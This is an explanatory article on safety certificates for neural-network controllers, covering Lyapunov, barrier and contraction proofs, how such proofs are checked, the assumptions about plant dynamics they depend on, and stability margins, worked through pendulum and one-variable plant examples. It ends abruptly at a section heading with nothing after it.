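# Safety certificates for learned controllers: dynamics assumptions and stability margins

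## What is a learned controller, and what does a safety certificate prove about it?

A controller is the rule by which a machine turns measurements into commands for its motors, valves or switches, usually many times a second. Engineers traditionally write this rule as a formula. In a learned controller, or policy, training sets the numbers in the rule, which is often a neural network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical fields that use such networks.

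Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether it will keep a machine upright. A safety certificate is a function or matrix used to prove how a mathematical model of the machine behaves under the network's control. If the certificate satisfies a short list of inequalities, a theorem guarantees that the modeled machine settles at its target, or that it never enters a set of forbidden states.

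### The machine, the model and the policy

A rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at its foot falls over if left alone. The rod, weight and motor are the plant, the physical system under control. Its state is the angle θ between the rod and the vertical and the speed ω at which that angle changes. Sensors supply measurements of the whole state in this example, but in many machines they measure only part of it and the controller has to estimate the rest. The control input is the motor's torque, τ.

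To prove anything about the rod one needs equations for it. The nominal model is the single set of equations that stands for the plant in a design or a proof. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use this one:

dθ/dt = ω

m l² dω/dt = m g l sin θ + τ − 0.1 ω

Gravity tips the rod over, friction slows it, and the motor can apply up to 6 newton-metres of torque in either direction. The mass m is 0.15 kilograms and the length l is half a metre, so gravity exerts at most about 0.74 newton-metres, roughly an eighth of the motor's maximum. The policy is a network with 177 trained parameters. Every 0.05 seconds, it takes in θ and ω and outputs τ.

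The torque moves the rod, the movement changes the measurements, and the new measurements change the torque, so the plant and controller form a closed loop. Replacing τ in the equations with the policy's formula gives dx/dt = f(x), where x is the whole state and no free input remains. The certificates described below for a fixed policy are all statements about f. The target, upright and at rest, is an equilibrium because f is zero there, so a rod that starts there stays there. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the rod ends up at the target.

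### Three kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov function V generalises the idea of energy. A swing with friction loses energy until it hangs still, and one can know this without working out its path. In symbols, V must satisfy

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x other than 0,

with the target placed at x = 0. The last expression is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. If V falls everywhere in a region that trajectories cannot leave, they have nowhere to go but the target. For a model that advances in steps, V must be lower after each step than before it.

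A case simple enough for hand calculation shows how much such a function delivers. Let the policy be the formula τ = −m g l sin θ − θ, which cancels gravity and then pulls the rod back like a spring. (The torque stays within the motor's limit for any angle up to half a turn.) The closed loop becomes 0.0375 dω/dt = −θ − 0.1 ω. The obvious candidate is the energy of the spring plus that of the motion, but this energy stops falling whenever the rod is momentarily still, even at a large angle. A small cross term repairs the defect:

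V = 0.5 θ² + 0.0375 θω + 0.01875 ω²

dV/dt = −θ² − 0.1 θω − 0.0625 ω²

The first line is positive and the second negative at every state except upright rest. These two lines therefore cover infinitely many motions, assuming the mass, length and friction are known exactly.

A barrier function h proves something different, namely that the state never leaves a safe set. One chooses h to be non-negative only at safe states and then shows that, for some positive number a,

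dh/dt ≥ −a h.

The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so h at time t is at least h(0) times e^(−at), which never becomes negative. For the rod, we can use h = 0.12 − V. Since V falls, h rises, and V can be below 0.12 only while the rod is within half a radian (29 degrees) of the vertical. Any Lyapunov function yields a barrier in this way. The converse is false, because a rod can satisfy a barrier condition while wobbling forever inside the safe set.

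A control barrier function has to satisfy only a weaker version of the barrier condition. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, require only that, at each state in the set, some permitted input satisfies the inequality. This proves that the set can be kept safe, but it applies to a particular network only if that network, or a filter that corrects its commands, chooses such inputs. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, instead check the inequality for one fixed policy.

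Contraction compares trajectories with each other. A contraction metric M(x) is a matrix that acts as a ruler for small displacements at the state x, and the ruler may vary from place to place. Write J for the matrix of partial derivatives of f. If the matrix

M J + JᵀM + dM/dt + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in a region, for some rate c > 0, then two trajectories that start a distance d apart are at most e^(−ct) d apart after time t. Both must stay in the region, and so must the shortest path between them, as Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, point out. The property is useful when the target moves: a drone that has to follow a planned path needs its actual flight to converge on the plan. In the rod example the closed loop is linear, so the gap between two motions obeys the same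 equation as a single motion, and the V found above already measures a distance that shrinks.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

Once the policy is a network, f contains hundreds of terms or more, too many to find V by algebra. The usual remedy is to make V a network too and train it together with the policy. The training penalty at each state is the amount by which V falls short of a required drop. For the rod, Ledesma Martin and Pauli use max(0, V(next state) − V(present state) + δ), where δ is the smallest drop they want.

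Training both networks from random weights often fails to converge, so training proceeds in stages. The policy first learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, the textbook optimal controller for a linear approximation of the plant. Then V learns to suit that policy, and finally the two train together. Every ten rounds of this joint training, a gradient search looks for states where V rises and adds them to the training data. At the end, a checker examines the whole region. If it finds a state that violates the inequality, that state permanently joins the training data and training resumes. This repeats until the checker finds no violations.

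The structure of the network affects how many times this loop must repeat. Ledesma Martin and Pauli design one kind of V to be positive away from the target whatever its weights, so only the decrease needs checking. On the pendulum, this V passed on the first attempt in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 attempts on average.

One way to check infinitely many states is to use a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution. The solver looks for a state in the region at which V does not fall, and the certificate holds if the solver proves that there is none. *dReal*, the solver that most of this literature uses, can handle functions such as sines and exponentials, but it works with a small numerical tolerance. If it reports that no such state exists, that result is a proof, but if it reports that one does, the result may be an artefact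 of the tolerance, and Cao and colleagues count it as inconclusive.

The faster method is branch-and-bound. It begins with bound propagation, which bounds the network's output over a whole box of states at once. The network's linear layers are easy to handle, but a typical neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has a kink. If the neuron's input x ranges from −1 to 3 over the box, the checker replaces the graph with two straight lines that enclose it, zero below and 0.75(x + 1) above. Carrying such lines through every layer, and through similar enclosures of the plant's equations, gives an upper bound on dV/dt that holds for every state in the box. If the bound is negative, the checker has certified the entire box.

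Often the bound is too loose to be conclusive. The checker then splits the box, or treats "neuron on" and "neuron off" as separate cases, and bounds each part again. Smaller parts contain fewer kinks, so their bounds are tighter. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the splitting as continuing until every part passes or one yields a real counterexample.

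Even the order of a multiplication can cause this looseness. Harapanahalli and colleagues write the same contraction condition in two algebraically equal ways and propagate the same ranges through both. One version gives values between −5.75 and 1.5, which doesn't prove the condition, while the other proves it by giving values between −5 and 0.

Branch-and-bound is much faster than solvers. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) checked a learned pendulum controller in 1,480 seconds with the solver *dReal* and 3.6 seconds with branch-and-bound. For one barrier function, Vertovec and colleagues report 635 seconds with a solver and 1.7 seconds with their method. They also certified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in under two and a half minutes, while the solver ran out of time. Their hardest case still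 required three million regions and took 36 minutes.

Harapanahalli and colleagues put the bounds into the training penalty, so a penalty of zero is a proof and no separate check is needed. They trained a policy and a contraction metric for a ten-state quadrotor model over a region that includes tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The proof does not show that the quadrotor stays in that region or account for limits on the inputs. In simulation, some flights left the region and came back.

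In the newest work, by Cao and colleagues, a language model proposes a certificate, and a policy where one is needed, as explicit formulas. Satisfiability solvers check the conditions, and any they cannot settle go to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program verifies each step of a proof. In one example, a solver failed to settle a condition containing a cosine over an unbounded plane within 30 seconds, and the language model produced a valid Lean proof on its third try. The system certified the exact conditions for 81 of 105 test problems.

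### What a passed check establishes

A passed check shows that the inequality holds at every state in a bounded region, for the equations given to the checker. The guarantee people want, that the machine will reach its target, requires a little more, and how much of it holds depends on several details.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified that the Lyapunov function V decreases over a square in which θ and ω each run from −12 to 12, an area of 576. A trajectory could start inside the square, lower V at every step and still leave through a side, into a region where the decrease was not verified. The guarantee therefore covers only a set of the form V(x) < c that fits inside the square, because a trajectory on which V falls cannot leave such a set. For their best type of network, that set had an average area of 132, less than a quarter of the square. Verifying additional rings around the square,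 without retraining, raised the average to 821.

Numerical checkers have trouble near the target, because the decrease of V shrinks to zero there and they cannot tell a very small negative number from zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so they do not claim that the rod converges to exactly upright. Li and colleagues leave out a set of the form V(x) ≤ c₁ and prove that every trajectory enters it and stays there. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses *dReal* to certify a network that holds an iron ball at a set height, and handles the states close to the target with the linear approximation of the closed loop. The eigenvalues of that approximation all have real parts of −7.4 or lower, which proves stability near the target.

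The theorem also has premises that the inequality does not include. For instance, the policy must hold the plant still at the target. Li and colleagues tested networks that the developers of an earlier method had released and found that none did this. One gave an input of 0.37 where it should have given zero, so the target was not an equilibrium and the guarantee did not apply. Cao and colleagues ran older tools on 51 of their problems and obtained 19 certificates. When they rechecked these without numerical tolerances or excluded neighbourhoods, 11 passed.

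A certificate is a different kind of evidence from a good record in simulation. Each simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state, so even a million of them leave the states in between untested. Li and colleagues stopped their training early, before the stage that uses counterexamples, and tested the resulting pairs of policy and Lyapunov function V on a cart with a pole and on a planar quadrotor. The pairs passed in 100 per cent of simulation runs, but none passed the formal check. The policies may still have been sound, because the inequality concerns V as well as the policy and a poor V is enough to fail the check, but the simulation results could not have served as a proof. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, report that their numerical search over many states found no violation, and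 they add that this "is not a formal certificate".

For larger machines, simulation is often the only evidence available. Li and colleagues took 21 hours to formally check the cart and pole, which has four state variables. They spent 58 hours on the planar quadrotor, which has six, and proved only that trajectories do not leave one particular set. They had no proof for a full quadrotor, which has twelve. More than a million simulated flights converged, but a search kept finding states that violate the Lyapunov inequality.

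Simulation and proof both rely on the same model. Dawson, Qin and colleagues warned in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021) that guarantees may no longer hold when the deployed machine differs from the equations used in training. Some newer certificates, such as those in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), hold for every disturbance up to a stated size. Without such an allowance, if the weight on the rod is actually 0.2 kilograms or the motor responds slightly late, both the simulations and the proof describe a different machine from the one on the bench.

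## Where do assumptions about the dynamics enter the proof?

A heavier weight and a late motor both affect a Lyapunov proof at the same place, the expression for the rate at which V changes. By the chain rule,

dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x, u),

where f(x, u) stands for the plant's equations with the input u still free. The designer knows V and the policy exactly, down to the last weight. Nobody knows f in that way. It describes a physical object, and the proof uses it without establishing it, which makes it a dynamics assumption.

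Barrier functions depend on f in the same way. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) defines a barrier certificate B for a given model and requires ∇B·f(x) to be negative wherever B = 0. Methods that use measurements in place of textbook equations still need assumptions about the dynamics, but different ones. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* fits a model to recorded data and requires ∇V times that model to be negative. The result applies to the plant only if the plant's equations are a weighted sum of functions from a known list and the recordings are varied enough to determine the weights.

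Some controllers also use the model while the machine runs. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) filters a robot arm's torques. At each instant, the filter replaces the proposed torque with the nearest one for which V falls fast enough, using the model f to calculate how fast V falls. If f is wrong, the filter enforces the wrong inequality on V's rate of change.

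### A wrong number and a missing state

A plant with one state variable shows what is at stake:

dx/dt = x + b u, with the policy u = −2x.

Left alone, x grows. The number b is the strength with which the input acts. Take V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x(x + b u) = 2(1 − 2b)V.

If b = 1, dV/dt = −2V, and the stability proof is sound. If the motor is weaker than modeled and b is actually 0.4, then dV/dt = +0.4V, and x doubles every 3.5 seconds under the same controller. The algebra that produced −2V is correct, and a formal checker given b = 1 would accept it.

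This is an error in the known equations that changes one number but leaves the state x and the form of the equation the same. The formula shows that V still falls for every b above 0.5, so the same function certifies all of these plants. The designer only has to know that the real b is above 0.5.

Now set b back to 1 and let the motor respond gradually. The policy commands −2x, but the input that reaches the plant, still called u, approaches the command with a lag of T seconds:

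dx/dt = x + u

T du/dt = −u − 2x

The loop now has two state variables. Its eigenvalues solve s² + (1/T − 1)s + 1/T = 0, and both have negative real parts exactly when T is below 1 second. V = x² can no longer show this. At x = 1 and u = 0, dV/dt equals 2 whatever the value of T, so V rises there even if the motor is very fast and the loop is stable. A proof needs a function of both variables. For T = 0.5, one that works is

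W = 11x² + 6xu + 2u², with dW/dt = −2x² − 2u².

Lag, delay and structural flexing are unmodelled dynamics, which means the plant has hidden state variables that the nominal model lacks. Correcting a parameter in the model's dynamics f does not repair the proof, because the certificate V does not include those variables.

Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, simulated a point mass following a path that runs through a circular obstacle of radius 1.5, with a filter based on a barrier function to steer it around. The mass clears the obstacle on the nominal model. With a delay of 0.13 seconds between command and force, the commands oscillate while the filter is active and the mass cuts slightly into the obstacle. Longer delays produce larger violations.

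Seiler and colleagues explain that the difference between the commanded and the delivered force depends on the controller's own commands. For a delay τ, the difference is u(t − τ) − u(t), which is larger when the controller reacts more sharply. It is therefore inaccurate to treat the difference as an outside disturbance, like wind, and allow for its largest size.

### What a certificate commonly assumes

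A certificate for a learned controller usually relies on several other assumptions about the plant and its electronics. The plant above, with b = 1, is simple enough that we can work out by hand what happens when each assumption fails.

The policy needs the state but receives only a measurement of it. If the sensor reads x + e, the command becomes −2x − 2e, so the sensor error enters the plant as an unwanted input. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats estimation errors the same way for barrier functions. For constant e, x settles at −2e instead of zero. A controller that estimates unmeasured parts of the state also adds the estimator's state to the loop, which V(x) does not include. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) assumes a fully observed state and exact time derivatives, although its experiments compute the derivatives numerically.

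The motor lag violated the assumption about the model's order, meaning its number of state variables. Methods for plants with unknown equations also need this assumption. For example, *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (2025) assumes the state dimension is known in advance.

The input's effect has the sign and size of b, and either can change in service. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) point out in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* that the effectiveness of an aircraft's control surfaces varies with altitude and speed. If the sign is reversed, for instance by a swapped pair of wires, then dV/dt = +6V.

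With a delay of τ, the rate of change of V becomes 2x(t)² − 4x(t)x(t − τ). This depends on the past state x(t − τ), so the present state alone no longer determines whether V falls. The loop remains stable for delays of up to about 0.6 seconds, but proving this requires a function of the recent history of x.

A digital controller measures the state at intervals and holds its command in between. Many proofs replace the differential equation with steps, often by Euler's method, which assumes the present rate of change continues over the whole step. If the controller samples every 1.5 seconds, Euler's method gives a next state of −0.5 times the present one, so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step and the certificate passes. The exact factor is 2 − e^1.5, or about −2.5, so the real loop diverges. The discrepancy shrinks quickly with the interval, and at 0.05 seconds the two factors are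 0.950 and 0.949. Even an exact step model covers only the sampling instants, so a trajectory could leave a safe set and return between two of them.

Saturation is the limit on what an actuator can deliver. If u cannot exceed 1 in size, then dx/dt is at least x − 1, which is positive for every x above 1. No policy can bring the plant back from there, so V = x² cannot prove stability beyond that point. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* builds the limit into the policy by ending the network in a function that levels off at the actuator's limits. The proof then applies to commands that the actuator can carry out. It still requires the available input to be strong enough, which *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) states explicitly as a "sufficient control authority condition".

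A disturbance bound is an assumption about how large outside disturbances, such as wind, can be. Adding a constant disturbance d to dx/dt = −x gives dx/dt = −x + d, so x settles at d instead of at the target, 0. A proof that assumes disturbances no larger than D can show that x ends up within D of the target. If a disturbance exceeds D, that guarantee no longer applies.

Violating two assumptions together can also destabilize a loop when testing each violation separately would reveal nothing alarming. With a motor limited to 1 and no push, the loop is stable from any start within 1 of the target. With a push of 0.6 and an unlimited motor, x settles at 0.6. With both the limit and the push, the motor reaches its limit before it can balance the push, and x diverges from every starting state except x = −1.6.

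A model's equations hold only over some region. Lehtomaki and colleagues write that a typical model is reasonably accurate for inputs up to a certain amplitude and rate of change, but that the plant may behave very differently beyond those limits. Modelers rarely write the limits down, since "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory". A checker can verify the certificate V over any box the user specifies, including one where the equations no longer hold.

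### Why no guarantee is free of assumptions

It is natural to ask whether enough data could take the place of all this. There is a short argument that they cannot.

1. A guarantee covers states at which nobody has measured the plant.
2. Any finite set of measurements fits many plants, which differ elsewhere.
3. The policy fails on some of these plants.
4. The guarantee therefore needs something other than the measurements to exclude them.

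The first premise is that the machine will encounter states or conditions that were not measured, which is why a guarantee is needed. If it only revisited measured states under measured conditions, a record of those measurements would be enough.

The next two can be shown by construction. Suppose engineers measure the plant at x = 0, 1 and 2, with as many different inputs as they like, and find dx/dt = x + u every time. The plant

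dx/dt = x + u + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

gives exactly the same readings. Near zero the extra term is about 2x, so under u = −2x the loop obeys dx/dt ≈ x and moves away from the target. A start slightly below zero runs away for good. Measuring more states does not close the gap, because one can add a factor to the product for each new state and choose a coefficient large enough to keep the target unstable.

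Recordings made while the policy is in control are even weaker evidence about the dynamics. Under the policy u = −2x, the plants dx/dt = x + u and dx/dt = 3x + 2u produce identical trajectories, since both reduce to dx/dt = −x. If retraining changes the policy to u = −1.2x, the loop remains stable on the first plant but diverges on the second.

In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) survey methods that derive formal guarantees from data. They find that these methods rely on limited steepness, known structure or random sampling to exclude the unwanted plants.

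A Lipschitz constant measures steepness as an upper limit on how fast dx/dt can change from one state to the next. In the example, a limit of 2 would exclude the troublesome plant, whose slope reaches 3 at x = 0. But the readings cannot supply that limit, because the slope between any two measured states is 1. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that, in general, a sample that misses some states supports a lower confidence bound on the constant but no upper one, because the constant is the largest slope over all states. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) needs a valid constant and acknowledges that its method is therefore "not completely model-free". *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (2026) certifies an unknown plant from its trajectories, but assumes that the plant preserves the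 order of its states and that the constants for both the state and the disturbance are known.

Structure usually means a list of functions that can occur in the equations. If the list contains only x and u, two suitable measurements determine the example plant completely. The list alone rules out the cubic alternative, since the measurements fit both plants. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one recorded trajectory, but it assumes noise-free data and a list that includes every term in the real plant. Extra terms do no harm if the data are rich enough to determine their weights, but a missing term may go unnoticed, as the cubic one would here.

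Random sampling gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a certain one. If the samples are independent, a certificate that holds at all of them is unlikely to fail on more than a small fraction of new samples from the same source. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) quote a formula for convex problems. It states that (2/α)(ln(1/β) + m) samples suffice for a failure probability of at most α with confidence 1 − β, where m is the number of free parameters in the certificate. With ten parameters, about 3,400 samples suffice for a failure probability of at most 1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence.

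Wu and colleagues consider strong guarantees over long periods generally infeasible for a random plant about which nothing is known, not even a Lipschitz constant. They instead prove that, with high confidence, all but a small fraction of the safe states are very likely to lead to another safe state at the next step. They propose applying this guarantee afresh at every step, but a 0.99 probability of staying safe at each step compounds to about 0.37 over 100 independent steps. A controlled machine also spends most of its time near its target, which might lie in the small fraction of states that the guarantee excludes.

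Independence also makes the data harder to collect, because each sample should come from a separate run. A method based on steepness needs runs started from every cell of a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Samari and colleagues conclude that both approaches are suited mainly to simulators. The user then needs to know how well the simulator matches the machine.

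*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it says an advantage of certificate methods is that they do not require an explicit system model. That is correct if "explicit" means a written formula, because one can evaluate dV/dt at a measured state using the state's measured rate of change instead of a model. But extending the result to the states between the measured ones requires one of the assumptions above.

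### The unknown sign and the adaptive reply

The sign of b is a clear example. For u = −kx, stability requires k > 1 if b = 1 and k < −1 if b = −1, so no fixed gain k stabilises both plants. A neural network that sees only the present state cannot stabilise both either, because at any positive x, decreasing x requires u < −x if b = 1 and u > x if b = −1. Every certificate for such a network on this plant therefore assumes the sign of b.

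Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gain during operation, look like a counterexample. The control theorist Stephen Morse had conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could cope with an unknown sign, and the mathematician Roger Nussbaum refuted the conjecture in 1983, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give the resulting law in its simplest form:

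u = N(k)x, dk/dt = x².

The gain N(k) swings between positive and negative values in ever wider sweeps as k grows. *Funnel control* (2023), a survey, gives k² cos k as an example. The proof takes a few lines. Since d(x²)/dt = 2x²(1 + bN(k)) and x² = dk/dt, integration gives

x² = x₀² + 2(k − k₀) + 2b∫N dk,

with the integral running from the initial value k₀ to k. If k grew forever, the sweeps of N would at some point make the right-hand side negative, whichever sign b has. A square cannot be negative, so k stops growing, and x goes to zero. The oscillation is essential: according to *A Note on Nussbaum-type Control and Lie-bracket Approximation* (2021), Morse's conjecture is true for controllers of the plant's own order built from polynomials or their ratios.

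The proof therefore doesn't require knowing the sign of b, but it does require a plant with exactly one state variable and a perfect sensor. It also guarantees less than an ordinary Lyapunov proof. With b = −1 and k starting at zero, by the formula x climbs to about 7 before it turns back, even from a start of 0.001, because the controller first sweeps through the wrong gains. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, criticise a related controller for such excursions. They also show that measurement noise can make gains of Nussbaum's type fail. The noise keeps the measured x² from dying away, so k continues to grow and the gain may never settle. In their simulation, a sensor error of 0.25 sin 100t was enough to cause this failure.

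Hidden states can also make the scheme fail. If the motor has a lag T, the two eigenvalues of the loop sum to 1 − 1/T for any gain. When T is above 1 second, this sum is positive, so no constant gain of either sign stabilises the plant and a search over gains will fail.

Fu and Barmish offer a controller without the large excursions, but it requires an upper bound on the plant's order and bounds on its parameters. They note that these conditions exclude plants with arbitrarily fast hidden lags. The classical adaptive schemes before Nussbaum's assumed that the order, the sign and other properties were known. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined existing algorithms under fast unmodelled dynamics and disturbances, and found two operators with infinite gain in the equations that govern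 the algorithms' errors. Adaptation replaces one assumption with others, which can be worthwhile when the sign is in doubt and the order is not.

### Does model-free training avoid the problem?

Model-free reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, without using equations for the plant in the training algorithm. When the trials run in a simulator, the policy still depends on a model, because a simulator combines a nominal model with an integration scheme, a time step and assumptions about friction, contact and delay. Even a perfect score in the simulator is evidence only of how the policy performs on that model.

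A test rig is a better source because its physics is real, but it is one specimen tested over a few weeks, and the policy will run on others. The US military specification for flight control systems, which Lehtomaki and colleagues quote, lists reasons why an aircraft's dynamics differ from those assumed, including manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear, off-nominal power supplies and calibration errors during maintenance. If the rig's motor has b = 1 and a worn motor in the field has b = 0.4, training on the rig leads to the same divergence as training on equations. Even a policy trained on the machine it will control depends on that machine's dynamics staying similar after training.

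Fitting a neural network to the plant still leaves a mismatch between the model and the real dynamics, which Samari and colleagues describe as hard to quantify. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) builds safety into the structure of the learned equations, but its guarantees concern the state space of the learned model. If the plant differs from that model, the guarantees extend to it only where the user can characterise the difference explicitly.

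A controller can keep learning during operation and so track changes that tests on a rig would not have shown. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, flew a 38-gram quadrotor around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A network re-estimates the gap between the nominal model and the observed motion twice a second, a statistical procedure updates an error bound on that estimate ten times a second, and a barrier-based filter computes commands a hundred times a second. The guarantee holds with a stated probability. It assumes much less than an exact model, but it still requires a nominal model and Lipschitz limits on the dynamics and the trajectory.

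### A template for a well-stated certificate

Since assumptions are unavoidable, a certificate is useful to the extent that an engineer can identify them and compare them with the machine. Six entries cover most of what must be stated. The table gives these entries for the example plant, with an uncertain b and a disturbance d.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | x never leaves the range −1 to 1, and from 5.4 seconds onward it stays between −0.2 and 0.2 |
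| Region | Every starting state from −1 to 1 |
| Uncertainty set | dx/dt = x + b u + d, where b lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and may vary over time; no further state variables; the actuator delivers any command up to 2 in size |
| Disturbances | d of any shape, never above 0.1 in size; exact measurements |
| Timing | The controller measures x every 0.05 seconds and holds u = −2x until the next measurement; no delay |
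| Method of check | By hand, from the exact solution between measurements |

If x has size X at a measurement, then s seconds later, for s up to 0.05, its size is at most (1 − 0.6E)X + 0.1E, where E = e^s − 1. If X is above 1/6, this bound shrinks towards 1/6, which proves both parts of the property.

Filling in the entries gives an engineer something to test, which the bare statement "the closed loop is stable" does not. The engineer can measure b on a cold day with a low battery, time the electronics, and check whether gusts exceed 0.1. An entry can also show that the certificate does not apply. For example, a motor lag of a hundredth of a second puts the real plant outside this uncertainty set. The loop would almost certainly remain stable, but proving it would require adding the lag to the set and finding a function of both x and u.

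## How do stability margins measure tolerance to model error?

A stability margin is the size of the smallest model error of a stated kind that makes the closed loop unstable. We have already calculated three margins for the plant dx/dt = x + b u with the policy u = −2x. Before the loop becomes unstable, b can fall from 1 to 0.5, the motor lag can grow to 1 second, or the delay can grow to about 0.6 seconds. Each of these limits needed its own calculation, but for linear loops a general method requires only the loop's response to sine waves.

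### The loop at one frequency

A sine wave fed into a stable linear system eventually comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and a shift in time. Both changes can be written as one complex number, whose magnitude is the ratio of output height to input height and whose angle is the shift, with a full cycle counting as 360 degrees. The frequency response gives this number for each frequency ω, in radians per second.

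To calculate it, one writes s in place of d/dt and then sets s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. The example plant with b = 1 becomes s x = x + u, so x = u/(s − 1), and 1/(s − 1) is its transfer function. (This plant is unstable, so nobody could measure its response on its own, but engineers can measure it while a controller keeps the loop stable.) The policy u = −kx multiplies by k, and the product of controller and plant is the loop transfer function

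L(s) = k/(s − 1).

L excludes the minus sign in the policy, so a sine wave of frequency ω is multiplied by −L(jω) each time it travels around the loop. If L(jω) = −1, the wave returns unchanged and continues forever. This is the border between stability and instability, so −1 is the critical point.

The same stability boundary follows from the closed-loop poles, which are the solutions of 1 + L(s) = 0. These poles are the eigenvalues of the closed loop, and the loop is stable when they all have negative real parts. The example has one pole, at s = 1 − k. Small changes in the loop move the poles only a little, so a stable loop becomes unstable when a pole reaches the imaginary axis at some s = jω, where L(jω) = −1.

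Two more functions describe the closed loop:

S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

The sensitivity S is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. The complementary sensitivity T (which denoted the motor lag in the previous section) measures how much sensor noise reaches the output. Since S + T = 1, no controller can make both small at the same frequency. The distance from L(jω) to the critical point is 1/|S|, so the loop is closest to instability at the frequency where |S| peaks.

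### Gain, phase and delay

The gain margin measures how far a positive factor g multiplying L can move from 1 before a pole reaches the imaginary axis. In the example, the pole moves to 1 − gk, which is zero when g = 1/k. With k = 2, the gain can therefore fall to half its modeled value or rise without limit.

The phase margin is the angle through which L must rotate, with its size unchanged, to reach −1. Rotation can bring L to −1 only at a frequency where |L| = 1, called the gain crossover. In the example, |L| = k/√(ω² + 1), so the crossover is at √(k² − 1) radians per second, and the angle between L and −1 there is arctan √(k² − 1). For k = 2, the crossover is at 1.73 radians per second and the phase margin is 60 degrees.

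A delay of τ seconds shifts the phase of a sine wave of frequency ω by ωτ radians, so higher frequencies shift more. The delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency, here 1.047/1.73, or about 0.60 seconds. If a loop has several crossovers, its delay margin is the smallest of the values calculated at each one.

A more aggressive policy, u = −10x, gives a different set of margins:

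| Model error | u = −2x | u = −10x |
|---|---|---|
| Gain may fall to | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gain may rise to | no limit | no limit |
| Phase margin | 60 degrees | 84 degrees |
| Delay margin | 0.60 s | 0.15 s |
| Motor lag must stay below | 1 s | 1 s |

Calling either policy "more robust" is meaningless without naming the error. The policy with k = 10 tolerates a weak battery better, while the one with k = 2 tolerates slow electronics better. Both have the same limit on how gradually the motor can respond. Although k = 10 gives the larger phase margin, it gives the smaller delay margin because its crossover is at 9.95 radians per second, where even a short delay is a large fraction of a cycle.

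In *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) report the same trade-off in a two-state system with a barrier-function filter. Their redesign raised the phase margin from 33.8 to 90.8 degrees but cut the delay margin from 1.50 to 1.18 seconds.

Their aircraft example shows that margins also depend on whether such a filter is active. An active filter adds a correction to the ordinary controller's commands, which creates a new loop with its own L. For the roll and yaw of a mid-size aircraft with a limit on roll rate, the phase margin is about 73 degrees while the filter is idle and 2.88 degrees while it is active. Suppose the hardware delivers the correction at κ times its intended strength. The safety proof holds only if κ is at least 1, and the active loop is stable only if κ is below 1.018, so an actuator 2 per cent too strong loses the stability guarantee.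 Mousavi and colleagues then chose new gains for the ordinary controller, which raised the upper limit on κ to 16.58.

The place where the error enters matters too. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems*, a study of an aircraft that rocks from side to side, pairs an optimal controller with an observer that estimates disturbances. In *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) the loop tolerates any increase in gain at the plant's inputs, but an increase of 32 decibels in the yaw-rate measurement destabilises it. (A gain factor g is 20 log₁₀ g decibels, so 6 decibels is a factor of 2 and 32 decibels a factor of 40.)

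### Two errors at once

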